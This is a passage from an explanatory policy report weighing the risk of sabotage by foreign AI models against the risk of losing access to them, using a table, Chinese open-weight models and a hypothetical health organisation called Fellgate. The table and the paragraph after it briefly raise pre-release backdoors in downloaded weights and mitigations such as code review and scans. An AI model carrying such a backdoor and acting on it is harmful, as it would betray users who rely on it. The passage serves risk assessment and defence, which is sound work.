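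| | Fear of sabotage | Fear of being cut off |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | The model does something harmful that its user didn't ask for | The user loses the model, its updates or the right to use it |
| A hosted foreign model | The host can change the model at any time | The host or its government can end access at once |
| Downloaded foreign weights | Any pre-release backdoor stays in the copy | The copy keeps working, but later versions may not arrive |
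| What would help? | Limited passwords and connections, code review and scans | A stored copy and a tested replacement from another supplier |

Downloading weights therefore protects well against a sudden cut-off but poorly against a backdoor. This helps explain why a foreign government might prefer a Chinese open-weight model to an American hosted one without trusting China more. Such a government considers losing access more likely than a backdoor, and after June 2026 it could cite an example of a cut-off. There is no comparable public example of a planted backdoor in a leading model.

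Using Chinese open weights doesn't entirely remove the risk of being cut off. The House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. China's commerce ministry has proposed export controls that could cover the strongest ones. Fellgate could keep running the version it had downloaded, as long as the licence allowed it, but its competitors might switch to a better model.

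Some precautions against sabotage increase dependence on a single supplier, and vice versa. If a country bans all foreign models to avoid sabotage, it may be left with one domestic supplier and no alternative if that supplier fails or raises its prices. If Fellgate keeps three models from three countries so that it can switch at any time, it has to trust three developers instead of one. It could reduce that problem by keeping the two spare models disconnected and occasionally testing them on work that contains no patients' details.
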